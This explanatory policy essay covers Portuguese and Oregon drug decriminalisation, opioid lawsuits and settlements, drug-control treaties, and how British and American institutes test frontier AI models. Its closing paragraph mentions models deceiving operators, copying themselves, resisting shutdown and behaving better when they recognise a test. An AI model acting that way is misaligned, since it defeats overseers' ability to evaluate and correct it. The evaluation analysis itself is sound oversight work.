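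Portugal was more cautious about harm reduction. A 2001 decree provided for supervised rooms where people could take drugs and for services to test what was in them, but neither began operating for almost twenty years. As of 2021, only hospitals and emergency services could give naloxone.

### How much the Portuguese law explains

New HIV diagnoses linked to injecting in Portugal fell from more than a thousand a year at the start of the century to a few dozen or fewer by the late 2010s. The share of prisoners held for drug offences fell from 44% in 1999 to 21% in 2008, and the total prison population fell 16.5% between 2000 and 2008, according to The Independent. Drug use rose slightly, but it also did so in Spain and Italy, which had not changed their laws.

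Truthdig's *A New Dawn for the Failed War on Drugs* reports that Portugal recorded 369 overdose deaths in 1999 and has had about 80 a year more recently. But officials found illicit drugs in 387 people who died in 2023 and classed only 80 of those deaths as overdoses, according to Donn's *Overdose deaths increase by 16%*. The earlier and later figures are comparable only if officials have classified overdoses in the same way throughout. Deaths probably did fall a good deal, since treatment expanded and HIV declined over the same years, but perhaps by less than the drop from 369 to 80.

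The law may deserve only part of the credit. Methadone and clean needles reduce HIV whether or not possession is a crime, and Portugal expanded both. The 1993 drug law had already made punishment for users almost symbolic, so ending it can't have reduced the prison population much. The fall in the prison share probably had more to do with how courts dealt with dealers. Rêgo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also warn against attributing these trends directly to decriminalisation. Still, drug users may have been more willing to seek treatment once they no longer feared a criminal record, though that effect is hard to separate from the effect of having more clinics.

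Portugal's later difficulties suggest that the services mattered. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the government cut funding for drug programmes from 76 million euros to 16 million, according to a 2023 *Washington Post* report cited by UNSW. Overdose rates in Lisbon almost doubled between 2019 and 2023, and residents complained about discarded needles. Legal protection had also weakened in 2008, when the Supreme Court ruled that possessing more than ten days' supply was a crime even for personal use. Criminal sentences for users then rose sharply. A recent amendment removed that limit for personal possession, according to the law firm PLMJ in *Change to the Anti Drugs Law*. Because funding and the law both changed, it is unclear how much each contributed to the difficulties, and UNSW's reviewers found no peer-reviewed evaluation of the system after 2020.

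### Oregon's Measure 110

Oregon voters passed Measure 110 in November 2020 with more than 58% of the vote. From 1 February 2021, a person caught with a small amount of drugs received a citation, much like a traffic ticket, with a maximum fine of $100. The state cancelled the fine if the person completed a health screening within 45 days, usually by calling a hotline. People who neither called nor paid faced no further penalty.

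Few people who received citations called the hotline. Of 7,227 recipients, 85 completed the screening through it, or little more than 1%, according to state court figures that Daviscourt cites in *3 years after decriminalizing hard drugs in Oregon*, an article hostile to the measure. Many police forces barely used the citations, because officers did not want to escalate an encounter over something that was no longer a crime. The first hotline contractor cost about 7,000 dollars for each call about a citation, according to state auditors in the Oregon Secretary of State's *Measure 110 Lacks Stability, Coordination, and Clear Results* (2025). Oregon already had several other hotlines for people with drug problems, and it closed this one in June 2025.

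Portugal and Oregon both treated drug use as a health issue and made treatment voluntary, but only Portugal made a first conversation compulsory. Anyone caught with drugs there had to meet a panel of three people who could arrange treatment that week. Oregon gave people a phone number and let them decide whether to call.

Oregon also had less treatment to offer. In 2020 it ranked last among American states for access to drug and alcohol treatment. Measure 110 was supposed to provide about $300 million every two years from cannabis taxes, but by April 2022 the money had funded no new treatment beds, and by June the state had paid out only $40 million. Three people ran the programme in 2021, in a health department that was also dealing with the pandemic. Most of the money went out only after August 2022, eighteen months after the penalties ended. A later audit found that construction delays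 and a shortage of staff were still holding services back, according to *Tight labor market among factors hampering Oregon Measure 110, new audit finds* (2023) from OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster.

The measure caused part of this problem. It ended criminal penalties three months after the vote, but a state cannot hire nurses and open clinics that quickly. Its supporters could have delayed decriminalisation until a certain number of treatment places existed. Some services did exist, but they were few and already stretched, so the auditors only slightly overstated the problem when they concluded that Oregon had decriminalised dangerous drugs "without any treatment system in place" for people with serious addictions.

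### The return of criminal penalties

Public drug use turned many Oregonians against the measure. People smoked fentanyl openly on the pavement in central Portland, and police officers said they could do little about it. By April 2023, 63% of voters wanted criminal penalties for possession back, according to a poll cited by OPB (2023). Business and political leaders then filed two ballot proposals to restore penalties for possessing hard drugs and to ban drug use in some public places.

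The legislature acted before voters could, passing House Bill 4002 in March 2024. The law made possession a misdemeanour again from 1 September, with up to 180 days in jail. It encourages but does not require police to send people to treatment instead of arresting them, which Oregon calls deflection. Each county decides whether to offer deflection and on what terms, and some have no programme, so a person's chance of reaching treatment instead of court depends partly on where police stop them.

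Oregon still funds treatment under Measure 110 even though decriminalisation has ended, and it awarded 391 million dollars in grants in 2025. Measure 110 had also put the money the state saved by punishing fewer people into the treatment fund, which received 37 million dollars this way in 2023–25. House Bill 4002 left those savings with public-safety agencies instead. Arrests for possession have risen steeply since that bill took effect.

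Oregon could have banned only public drug use and left possession at home decriminalised, which would have dealt with people's complaints. Instead, the legislature treated disorder in the streets as evidence against the whole measure.

### Overdose deaths in Oregon

Oregon recorded 816 overdose deaths in 2020 and 1,833 in 2023, according to Marijuana Moment, a news site that covers drug policy. That increase did more than anything else to discredit the state's decriminalisation law outside Oregon, though researchers still disagree about what caused the increase.

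Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, used synthetic control, which compares Oregon with a weighted mix of other states whose death rate closely tracked Oregon's before the law. The method counts any gap that opens afterwards as the law's effect. Synthetic Oregon had 796 accidental overdose deaths from February to December 2021, while the real Oregon had 977. The difference was 181 deaths, or 23%, and was revised to 182 in the version that the *Journal of Health Economics* published in 2023. Spencer also repeated the analysis for each of the other states as if it had passed the law, and none produced as striking a result. Campaigners for repeal soon cited the study.

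Joshi, Rivera and colleagues, in *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose* (2023), used the same method and reported no association. They followed deaths for three months longer and included suicides, homicides and deaths of unknown intent. The average gap was 0.268 deaths per 100,000 people a month, but 12 of the 49 comparison units did at least as badly when checked the same way, so chance could easily explain the gap.

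These two results are closer than they look. Both studies found more deaths than expected. In a state of 4.2 million people, Joshi and colleagues' estimate comes to about 11 extra deaths a month, and Spencer's to about 16. The studies differ mainly on whether the excess was large enough to rule out chance.

Neither study adjusted for the spread of fentanyl, but *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) did. Fentanyl took over the drug supply in New England in about 2014 and then moved west. The paper dated its arrival using the share of drug samples in police laboratories that contained it. In Oregon that share jumped in the first half of 2021, when Measure 110 also took effect.

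Almost every other state had already been through its own jump in fentanyl, so a synthetic Oregon made from those states would show deaths levelling off just as fentanyl was pushing them up in the real one. The gap would look like an effect of the new law. Zoorob and colleagues therefore used data from all the states to estimate how much deaths tend to rise when fentanyl's share rises, and adjusted for this in Oregon. The adjustment changed the result from 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people every half-year than expected to 0.51 fewer, which was not distinguishable from zero. The margin of error ran from 289 fewer deaths over two years to 117 more. The same adjustment also removed the statistically significant effect from one of Spencer's models. According to Scientific American, fentanyl should on this account have raised Oregon's rate from 11 deaths per 100,000 in early 2021 to 18 in late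 2022, which is almost exactly what happened.

For about two years this looked like the best answer. Then Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, estimated that decriminalisation had been followed by about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023, and argued that the fentanyl adjustment may hide part of the law's effect. Suppose police send 100 drug samples to the laboratory and 20 contain fentanyl. If possession stops being a crime, police may seize fewer drugs and send only 50 samples, of which 20 still contain fentanyl. Fentanyl's share then doubles to 40%, even though there is no more of it on the street. A model that adjusts for this share will attribute to fentanyl deaths that the law may have caused.

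Hall and colleagues still found more deaths than expected when they used other measures of fentanyl, such as fentanyl reports per head. They also found no similar excess in California, Nevada or Idaho, according to City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion piece by a critic of decriminalisation. That result counts against the fentanyl explanation, since the drug reached those states at about the same time.

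Gilmour, Dhungel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA*, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They dated the start of Oregon's rise in opioid deaths to December 2019, more than a year before the law took effect, and found no significant difference between Oregon and its neighbours afterwards. The neighbours are a sensible comparison because fentanyl reached them at a similar time. Washington is a poor one, though, because its supreme court struck down the state's possession law in the same month that Measure 110 took effect.

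The evidence that decriminalisation raised deaths is stronger now than it was in 2024, but it doesn't settle the question. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure a drug that nobody can count directly. There is also no good evidence that criminal penalties save lives. Deaths in Washington rose faster after the state made possession a crime again in 2021. In Oregon, deaths began to fall in March 2024, six months before penalties returned, and were 22% lower that year than in 2023, according to the Drug Policy Alliance's *The Truth about Overdose and Drug Decriminalization in Oregon* (2026). Deaths were falling across the country by then, so little of Oregon's decline can be attributed to Measure 110.

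### Capacity and blame

City Journal treats Oregon as a test of whether prohibition causes the drug crisis, and concludes that prohibition does not. The Drug Policy Alliance blames fentanyl, the pandemic and slow payments, and does not question the health frame. A three-year Portland State University project, reported by OPB (2025), also concluded that the pandemic and fentanyl mattered far more than decriminalisation.

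Supporters of almost any failed policy can say that a good idea was badly carried out. In Oregon this defence has real support, because the treatment money was late and the hotline was nearly useless. But it also implies that outcomes should have improved once the money arrived, and Hall and colleagues estimate that excess deaths grew over time, including in 2023, when the grants were being paid. Supporters can reply that a clinic needs years to build up its staff and gain patients' trust, and that fentanyl was still spreading. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they explain the estimated increase in deaths.

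Portugal is not a clean test of capacity either, because it had a national health service to which the commissions could send people, and its crisis involved heroin, which is much less deadly than fentanyl. A Portuguese-style commission might also have struggled in Portland in 2021. Still, Portugal's experience makes it hard to argue that decriminalisation must lead to disaster. Oregon's experience shows that a health frame can achieve little if the health department is not ready, and that voters may not wait until it is.

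Oregon's health department also failed to track results, the task a health frame should make easiest. The state has awarded about $800 million since 2021, but the auditors could not determine whether the money had reduced overdoses or even whether more people were getting treatment than in 2020. If a clinic reported 23 clients for harm reduction, the state could not tell whether the clinic had helped 23 people or one person 23 times. The department began collecting better data in October 2025, more than a year after the legislature restored criminal penalties.

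## Opioid lawsuits and drug treaties: drugs as a product and as a controlled material

American police and health departments had dealt mainly with people who used drugs or sold them illegally. Around 2017, states, counties and cities began suing the companies that had supplied prescription opioids legally, and they eventually filed thousands of cases seeking to hold the industry responsible for the opioid epidemic. The international drug treaties are much older and have little to do with blame. They treat drugs such as morphine and cocaine as dangerous materials with legitimate uses, and they require member governments to account for their supplies.

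### What the governments claimed

The plaintiffs accused manufacturers of marketing opioids deceptively by telling doctors that they were undertreating pain, exaggerating the drugs' benefits and playing down the risk of addiction. They accused distributors, the wholesalers that carry medicines from factories to pharmacies, of shipping suspiciously large orders without questioning or reporting them. They also accused pharmacies of filling prescriptions that showed obvious signs of abuse.

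Ordinary product liability did not suit these plaintiffs well. A claim for failure to warn normally belongs to the person the product injured, not to a county. The manufacturers could also point out that regulators had approved the drugs, that doctors decided whether to prescribe them, and that many of the dead had not taken the pills as prescribed.

Many governments therefore relied on public nuisance, a claim against someone who interferes with a right the whole public shares. It began in twelfth-century England as a criminal writ against people who blocked public roads or waterways. A government can bring the claim in its own name without proving each person's injury, and it can ask the court to make the defendant pay to end the nuisance, which for opioids meant years of treatment and prevention. The claim is loosely defined. *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (Beck, 2022), a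 critical commentary on such suits, repeats an old complaint that lawyers have applied the word "nuisance" even to "a cockroach baked in a pie".

### Oklahoma's nuisance case

Oklahoma sued three groups of manufacturers in June 2017. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, which left Johnson & Johnson as the only remaining defendant. The state dropped every claim against the company except public nuisance. After a 33-day trial without a jury, the judge ordered it to pay $572 million, later reduced to $465 million because of a calculation error, according to Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021). The money was to fund 21 government programmes for one year. The state appealed, seeking twenty years of funding, or about $9.3 billion.

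Oklahoma lost its entire case in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), when its Supreme Court ruled that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling prescription opioids. Over the previous century, the court had applied that law to crimes and to harms connected with property, such as polluted water, an overgrown hedge that blocked a street, and a house with forty cats.

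The court's main reason was that a public right is a right to something indivisible, like clean air or a public road. When a drug injures thousands of people, each has a private claim, and these claims do not add up to a public injury. The court also thought that Johnson & Johnson had lost control of its pills once it sold them, so it could not prevent or end their misuse. Finally, a nuisance claim has no time limit, whereas Oklahoma gives people two years to sue over a defective product, so a company could face nuisance lawsuits for decades over something it had sold lawfully.

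The vote was 5–1, and the one dissenter, Justice James Edmondson, thought the majority had read the statute too narrowly, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021). The majority's argument about control is the easiest to question, because Johnson & Johnson could not control what patients did with its pills but did control its own marketing, which was what the state complained about. The majority's objection to the size of the award was stronger. The company had sold 3% of the state's prescription opioids, and the trial judge had ordered it to pay for the harm done by all of them.

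The deeper disagreement was over whether an epidemic is one harm to a population or many separate injuries. Oklahoma had described its case as a defence of public health, and the court told it, in effect, to use product law instead. Other courts have since split, with Ohio's supreme court rejecting nuisance claims against pharmacies in 2024 and a federal appeals court reviving a West Virginia case against distributors in 2025. The same question could arise if governments sue over harm from chatbots to young people in general.

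### The settlements

Most defendants settled anyway, because they faced thousands of suits under the laws of fifty states, and a single verdict against them could be enormous. The table lists the largest national agreements, mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025).

| Company | Role | Maximum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) | Distributors | $21 billion | 18 years |
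| Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family | Manufacturer and its owners | $7.4 billion | 15 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | Manufacturer | $5 billion | 9 years |
| Walgreens | Pharmacies | $4.95 billion | 15 years |
| CVS | Pharmacies | $4.9 billion | 10 years |
| Teva | Manufacturer | $4.25 billion | 13 years |
| Walmart | Pharmacies | $3.1 billion | 6 years |
| Allergan | Manufacturer | $2.02 billion | 7 years |
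| Kroger | Pharmacies | $1.4 billion | 11 years |

The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised opioid makers, paid about $800 million. Some settlements are worth less in cash than their stated totals. Teva's total includes a ten-year supply of naloxone, the overdose antidote, which the agreement values at up to $1.2 billion. States that prefer cash get $240 million instead.

Purdue's case took longest because of its owners, the Sackler family. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and its first plan would have protected the Sacklers from all related lawsuits, including lawsuits by people who had not agreed to the plan. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law does not allow this. Under the new plan, creditors could keep their right to sue the family by accepting a smaller payment, and more than 99% of voting creditors supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's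 *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*.

The plan took effect on 1 May 2026. Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026) confirms that claimants who had not released the company's related parties could sue them from that day. Purdue has closed. The states appointed the board of its successor, Knoa Pharma, which will make medicines for addiction and overdose. The money is still arriving slowly. Colliander's *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, and that the proceeds will go towards the settlement.

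### Shipment data, marketing limits and company documents

The distributors' settlement created the most ambitious oversight tool, a clearinghouse for shipment data. For most of the epidemic, the DEA received sales reports from every distributor, but a distributor could not see what its competitors were sending to the same pharmacy. A small-town pharmacy could order 20,000 oxycodone pills a month from each of three distributors, and none of them would see the full 60,000.

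The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse* (2022) is an invitation to build a system that collects daily or similarly frequent sales data from all three distributors. State regulators can examine the data, and each distributor can see a pharmacy's total orders, with competitors' names removed. The system is also meant to flag pharmacies that sell far more than the local population would need, and doctors whose patients fill their prescriptions in unusual places. Later, it could hold suspicious orders before they leave the warehouse.

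The plan called for basic data by November 2023 and order blocking by about November 2025. It is unclear how much of this is working, since McKesson describes the clearinghouse in the future tense on an undated web page. The distributors have changed some practices without it. AmerisourceBergen's *Injunctive Relief What's Changing Overview* (2022) warned pharmacies to expect unannounced visits and automatic cancellation of flagged orders.

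Manufacturers accepted limits on marketing. For example, they may not base sales staff's pay on how many opioids they sell. Johnson & Johnson and Allergan agreed to stop selling opioids altogether, Allergan for about ten years. To close obvious loopholes, Endo's *Voluntary Opioid Operating Injunction* (2024) uses "promotion" to cover any practice that the company could reasonably expect to increase prescriptions, whatever the company calls it. Pharmacies must check prescriptions for warning signs and may not punish pharmacists who miss sales targets for controlled drugs.

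Some defendants also had to disclose internal documents. McKinsey and the advertising group Publicis agreed to publish documents about their opioid work, and Purdue's plan will release millions more. The University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University keep a public archive of such documents. Researchers can therefore read how a company planned a sales campaign fifteen years ago, but they cannot use the clearinghouse to look for the next cluster of suspicious pharmacies because it is confidential.

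### What came too late or was left out

The settlements mostly regulate prescription painkillers, which drove the first wave of the epidemic. Heroin and then illicit fentanyl drove the later waves. By the time the first distributor payments arrived in 2022, most victims were dying from illicit fentanyl, which none of these companies had shipped. Johnson & Johnson had stopped promoting its fentanyl patch in 2007 and its other main opioid by 2015, so its promise not to market opioids changed little. A lawsuit needs an injury and evidence of who caused it, and both took years to accumulate.

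Like the old waiver rules, the controls on shipments were meant for dealers but have also made addiction treatment harder to get. Distributors now limit each pharmacy's orders, and some pharmacies have reportedly become reluctant to stock buprenorphine, the addiction medicine, in case it pushes them over a limit. The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) requires the parties to consider access to addiction treatment before they add a drug to the list of those most often diverted, but shortages have still been reported.

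People who had taken the drugs received little. Purdue's is the only major settlement that pays some individual victims, and it sets aside roughly $850 million of its $7.4 billion for them. Mulvihill (2026) reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence* that payments are expected to be about $8,000 to $16,000 each. Some victims will get nothing because they cannot find prescription records from twenty years ago.

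No individual went to prison in Purdue's federal case either. The company pleaded guilty to misleading the DEA and paying doctors to prescribe its drugs, but prosecutors charged no employee or owner. The judge said she had jailed dealers for selling OxyContin, but "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". The penalties totaled $8.3 billion, of which the government agreed to collect $225 million to leave more for the other claimants.

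The agreements generally require governments to spend most of the money, often at least 85%, on fighting the opioid crisis. This improves on the 1998 tobacco settlement, which let states spend the money on almost anything. But the Congressional Research Service found that some states published nothing about their spending and others published only the recommendations of advisory committees. States that gave details listed items such as training for treatment staff, naloxone and lessons for schoolchildren. It is doubtful whether any federal agency has the power to check how the money is spent. As in Oregon, governments won the money before they had a reliable way to find out what it achieved.

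### How the treaties count drugs

American officials had learned early that the success of one country's drug laws depends on its neighbours' laws. After 1905, when the United States tried to restrict opium in its colony, the Philippines, the different policies of surrounding countries hindered the effort (Foster, 2023, *The Long War on Drugs*). In the early 1920s most illicit morphine, heroin and cocaine came from legal factories in western and central Europe, whose owners could export almost as much as they liked.

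A 1925 treaty introduced import certificates. To get permission to ship a drug, an exporter had to show a certificate from the importing government that named the buyer and the quantity. This prevented many false sales but did not limit how much the factories made. The next treaty, which the U.S. State Department published as *International Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs* (1931), limited production by adding up the world's medical needs.

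By 1 August, each government sent an international board its estimates for the coming year. The estimates covered how much of each drug the country's patients would need, how much its factories would convert into other drugs, and how large a reserve the government wanted. A separate committee of four, the Supervisory Body, examined the figures. It could ask for an explanation but could change an estimate only with the government's consent. If a government sent nothing, the committee made an estimate for it, even if the country had not joined the treaty. The committee published all the figures by 1 November, and they became the legal limit on the following year's manufacture and imports.

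Governments reported their imports and exports every three months. After the year ended, they reported what their countries had made, used, seized and kept in stock, and the board compared the figures with the estimates.

This can reveal diversion, the loss of legal drugs to the illegal market. In a hypothetical example, Country A makes no morphine. It expects its patients to need 100 kilograms and wants to raise its reserve from 20 to 30 kilograms, so it may import 110 kilograms. It buys from Countries B and C.

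| Return to the board | Morphine (kg) |
|---|---|
| Exports to A that B reports | 70 |
| Exports to A that C reports | 65 |
| Imports from B that A reports | 70 |
| Imports from C that A reports | 35 |
| A's stock at the start of the year | 20 |
| Amount used in A during the year | 90 |
| A's stock at the end of the year | 30 |

B and C together exported 135 kilograms to A, 25 more than A's limit. Once the board sees this, it must tell every treaty member, and they must refuse new exports to A for the rest of the year unless A justifies a higher estimate or the case is exceptional. A's and B's records of their trade match, but C sent 30 kilograms that A never recorded. Someone may have stolen the shipment on the way or used a forged import certificate. Another 5 kilograms are missing inside A, which started with 20 kilograms, received 105 and used 90. It should have 35 left but has only 30.

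These figures don't prove a crime, since a shipment that left C in December and reached A in January would produce the same gap, so the board asks for an explanation first. The method works because a smuggler would have to corrupt the records of two governments in matching ways. An agreement on AI might compare declarations about chips in the same way.

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 replaced most of the earlier treaties and kept this system. It also covers the cultivation of opium poppies, coca and cannabis. The International Narcotics Control Board now receives the estimates and statistics, and nearly every country takes part.

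The system can only find drugs that were once recorded, so it misses heroin from illegal poppy fields. It also doesn't check whether doctors prescribe appropriately, and the painkiller epidemic grew largely within the treaty's rules. If American doctors prescribe far too much oxycodone, the government can report the whole amount as medical need, and the accounts will still balance.

### Too little morphine

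The 1961 convention calls opioids indispensable for the relief of pain, yet many countries have hardly any. A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported in 2017 that of the about 299 tonnes of opioids, measured as morphine, distributed worldwide each year, low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. People with cancer in those countries commonly die with no painkiller stronger than paracetamol.

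The treaties are only partly to blame for morphine shortages. A government can raise its estimate at any time, and morphine is cheap to make. Many countries have too few doctors trained to prescribe it, or national laws much stricter than the convention requires. But officials often base next year's estimate on last year's use, so a country that has used almost no morphine asks for almost none. The board can seek an embargo on a country that imports too much but can only urge a country that imports too little to do better, so a system built to detect surplus can work as designed while patients go without morphine.

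### The League's comparison with weapons

Diplomats noticed early on that this system might work for weapons. In November 1932 Salvador de Madariaga, the Spanish delegate to the League of Nations, proposed that the League's disarmament conference study the drug system. The resulting League memorandum, *Analogies Between the Problem of the Traffic in Narcotic Drugs* (1933), compared the drug problem with that of arms. It concluded that the three stages of estimates, supervision and later checking could serve as a guide if governments first agreed on limits for arms. It also records that the planners of a proposed disarmament commission had already considered the drug board as a precedent.

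The memorandum cautions, though, that while arms are bulkier than drugs and harder to make in secret, governments own some arms factories and care far more about arms than about drugs. An illegal arms maker would probably have the state's help, whereas a drug smuggler usually has to deceive the state. International checks on governments would therefore matter more for arms.

The comparison had little practical effect. Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, and no general limit on arms followed. *The Evolution of the International Control of Narcotic Drugs*, a 1950 article, revived the idea for atomic energy. In 1933, the closest match to drugs was chemicals with both peaceful and military uses, but the conference's experts thought these could not be regulated in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 eventually regulated them, and it added international inspectors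 to the declarations. The drug boards have never had such inspectors.

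## Government testing of AI models: from safety institutes to national security

The first government bodies for frontier AI examined the product itself, unlike the drug boards, which only checked accounts. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Both were teams of scientists who tested frontier models by agreement with the companies that made them, and neither could order a company to do anything. By June 2025, both governments had removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

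In this field, safety usually means preventing harm that nobody intended, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot or a model ignoring its operator's instructions. Security means protecting against people who intend harm, whether they use a model to attack something else or attack the model itself. In Deborah Stone's terms, security deals with intentional causal stories, and safety mostly with inadvertent and mechanical ones. The two overlap when a model deceives its operators, because no person intends the harm, but engineers may have to guard against the model much as they would against a dishonest employee.

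### The British institute before and after Munich

The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute was meant to give the government its own source of knowledge, because companies were testing their own models to no common standard and outsiders could not check the results. Its four early priorities for testing were capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of human control. It would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for companies' decisions to release their systems. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework" and mentioned tools for finding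 bias in training data.

This mandate was broader than the agenda of the summit that launched the institute. The government's introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* focused on misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and job losses mostly to existing international bodies. So some of the narrowing that critics later attributed to the new name had begun before the institute opened.

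Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The table compares the institute's founding document with the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Part of one priority out of four | Central focus |
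| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the named examples | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the priority on society | Explicitly outside the focus |
| Psychological harm and manipulation | Part of the priority on society | No mention |
| Loss of human control | A priority of its own | No mention |
| Freedom of speech | Not a priority | Explicitly outside the focus |

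The institute also gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle still insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Their claim of continuity is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, but harder to accept for bias, which the institute had planned to measure and now would not.

The remark about freedom of speech is odd, since the institute had never made free speech a testing priority. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had complained about excessive worry over AI safety, and ministers may have had the US government in mind. If so, part of the new framing was diplomatic and had little to do with which risks the scientists considered serious.

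Concern about loss of control soon returned. In a written statement ten days after Munich, Kyle cited an international scientific report to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He called the institute critical to dealing with both (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

### The American centre

The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long. Yet the same statement made national security the main subject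 of CAISI's testing.

CAISI was to run unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, and oppose what the department saw as unnecessary regulation by other governments. That last task reflects a framing of AI as economic competition. The list of tasks does not mention bias or harm to ordinary users. It mentions covert or malicious behaviour by a model only in the item on adversaries' systems, so an American model that misbehaved on its own had no obvious place in the new mandate.

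As in Britain, the security work began before the institute was renamed. The American institute had already set up a taskforce on national-security testing with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that it kept growing under CAISI. The old institute also had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*, CAISI renegotiated these to suit the new administration, then added Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind in May 2026. The agreements allowed tests before and after a model's public release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days.

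### How a weapons-capability evaluation works

The main tool of both institutions is a test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The test begins with a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what he already knows, what he can afford, and where he is likely to get stuck.

Suppose a small group with some laboratory training wants to make a chemical weapon. The group must obtain materials, produce the substance, store it safely and release it. Imagine that its chances of getting through each stage, if it has completed the earlier ones, are 50%, 10%, 50% and 40%. Its overall chance is

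0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01, or 1%.

A model that raises the chance of success at the production stage from 10% to 30% triples the overall chance from 1% to 3%, while one that raises the chance of obtaining materials from 50% to 60% only increases it to 1.2%. Evaluators therefore want to test how much a model helps with the hardest stage. If the threat model is wrong about which stage that is, they may carefully measure help that barely changes the overall chance.

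Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they use substitutes. Specialists may write questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail, or volunteers may try a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. For hacking, evaluators can build a simulated company network with known flaws and see how far the model gets. They usually try to get the model's best performance by giving it extra tools and many attempts, and sometimes by using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise they may underestimate what the model can do, a problem that the British founding document called the "evaluation-capability gap".

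A high score proves little on its own, because the attacker might have managed just as well without the model. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* therefore describes "human uplift" tests, which compare what a bad actor could do with the model and what the same person could do with existing tools such as internet search. The "unaided" person in these studies still has a search engine. Uplift can be written as

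uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

In a hypothetical study of 200 volunteers, half get the model. Of the 100 without it, 12 complete the task, compared with 21 of the 100 who have it. The uplift is 9 percentage points, but with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +19 points. The model might not help at all, or it might help twice as much as measured. A larger study would narrow the range, but it would take time, and a company may have a newer model out before the results arrive.

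The last element is a threshold, the result that requires action, such as adding safeguards, limiting access or delaying a release. If an agency in this example had set the threshold at 15 points, the estimate of 9 would be below it, but the margin of error would include 15. A cautious official would treat the model as possibly dangerous, while a company with a launch date would probably say it had passed. No experiment can settle where the threshold should be, because that depends on how much risk people will accept and how much of a burden the safeguards would be.

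### When there is no attacker

Every part of this procedure assumes a hostile user. The threat model describes him, the volunteers play his role, and the comparison estimates what he gains. The method works well for the intelligence officer in the hospital example, who already believes a criminal is the cause, but much less well when the harm comes from ordinary use or from the model's own conduct.

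If a chatbot gives seriously dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, testers who read 3,000 typical conversations have a 97% chance of seeing none. But if the public has 50 million conversations a day with it, it will give such advice about 500 times a day. Testing for weapons capabilities is easier because one successful demonstration is enough to prove that a model can do something, while even hundreds of harmless conversations cannot prove that it always behaves well.

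There is also no natural comparison for a chatbot's bad advice to a lonely teenager. Testers can ask how well a criminal would do without the model, but without the model the teenager would not receive its advice at all. A sensible study would follow similar teenagers who do and do not use chatbots for months and compare their health. The British government seems to have understood this in 2023, when it planned to study effects on society partly after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the systems.

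Capability tests help up to a point in assessing a model's own conduct. In 2023 the British institute planned to measure whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to stop them. If a model cannot copy itself to another computer, evaluators can rule out that behaviour without knowing anything about the model's tendencies. Once a model can, they need to know whether it would, and in what circumstances. Tests may not show this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

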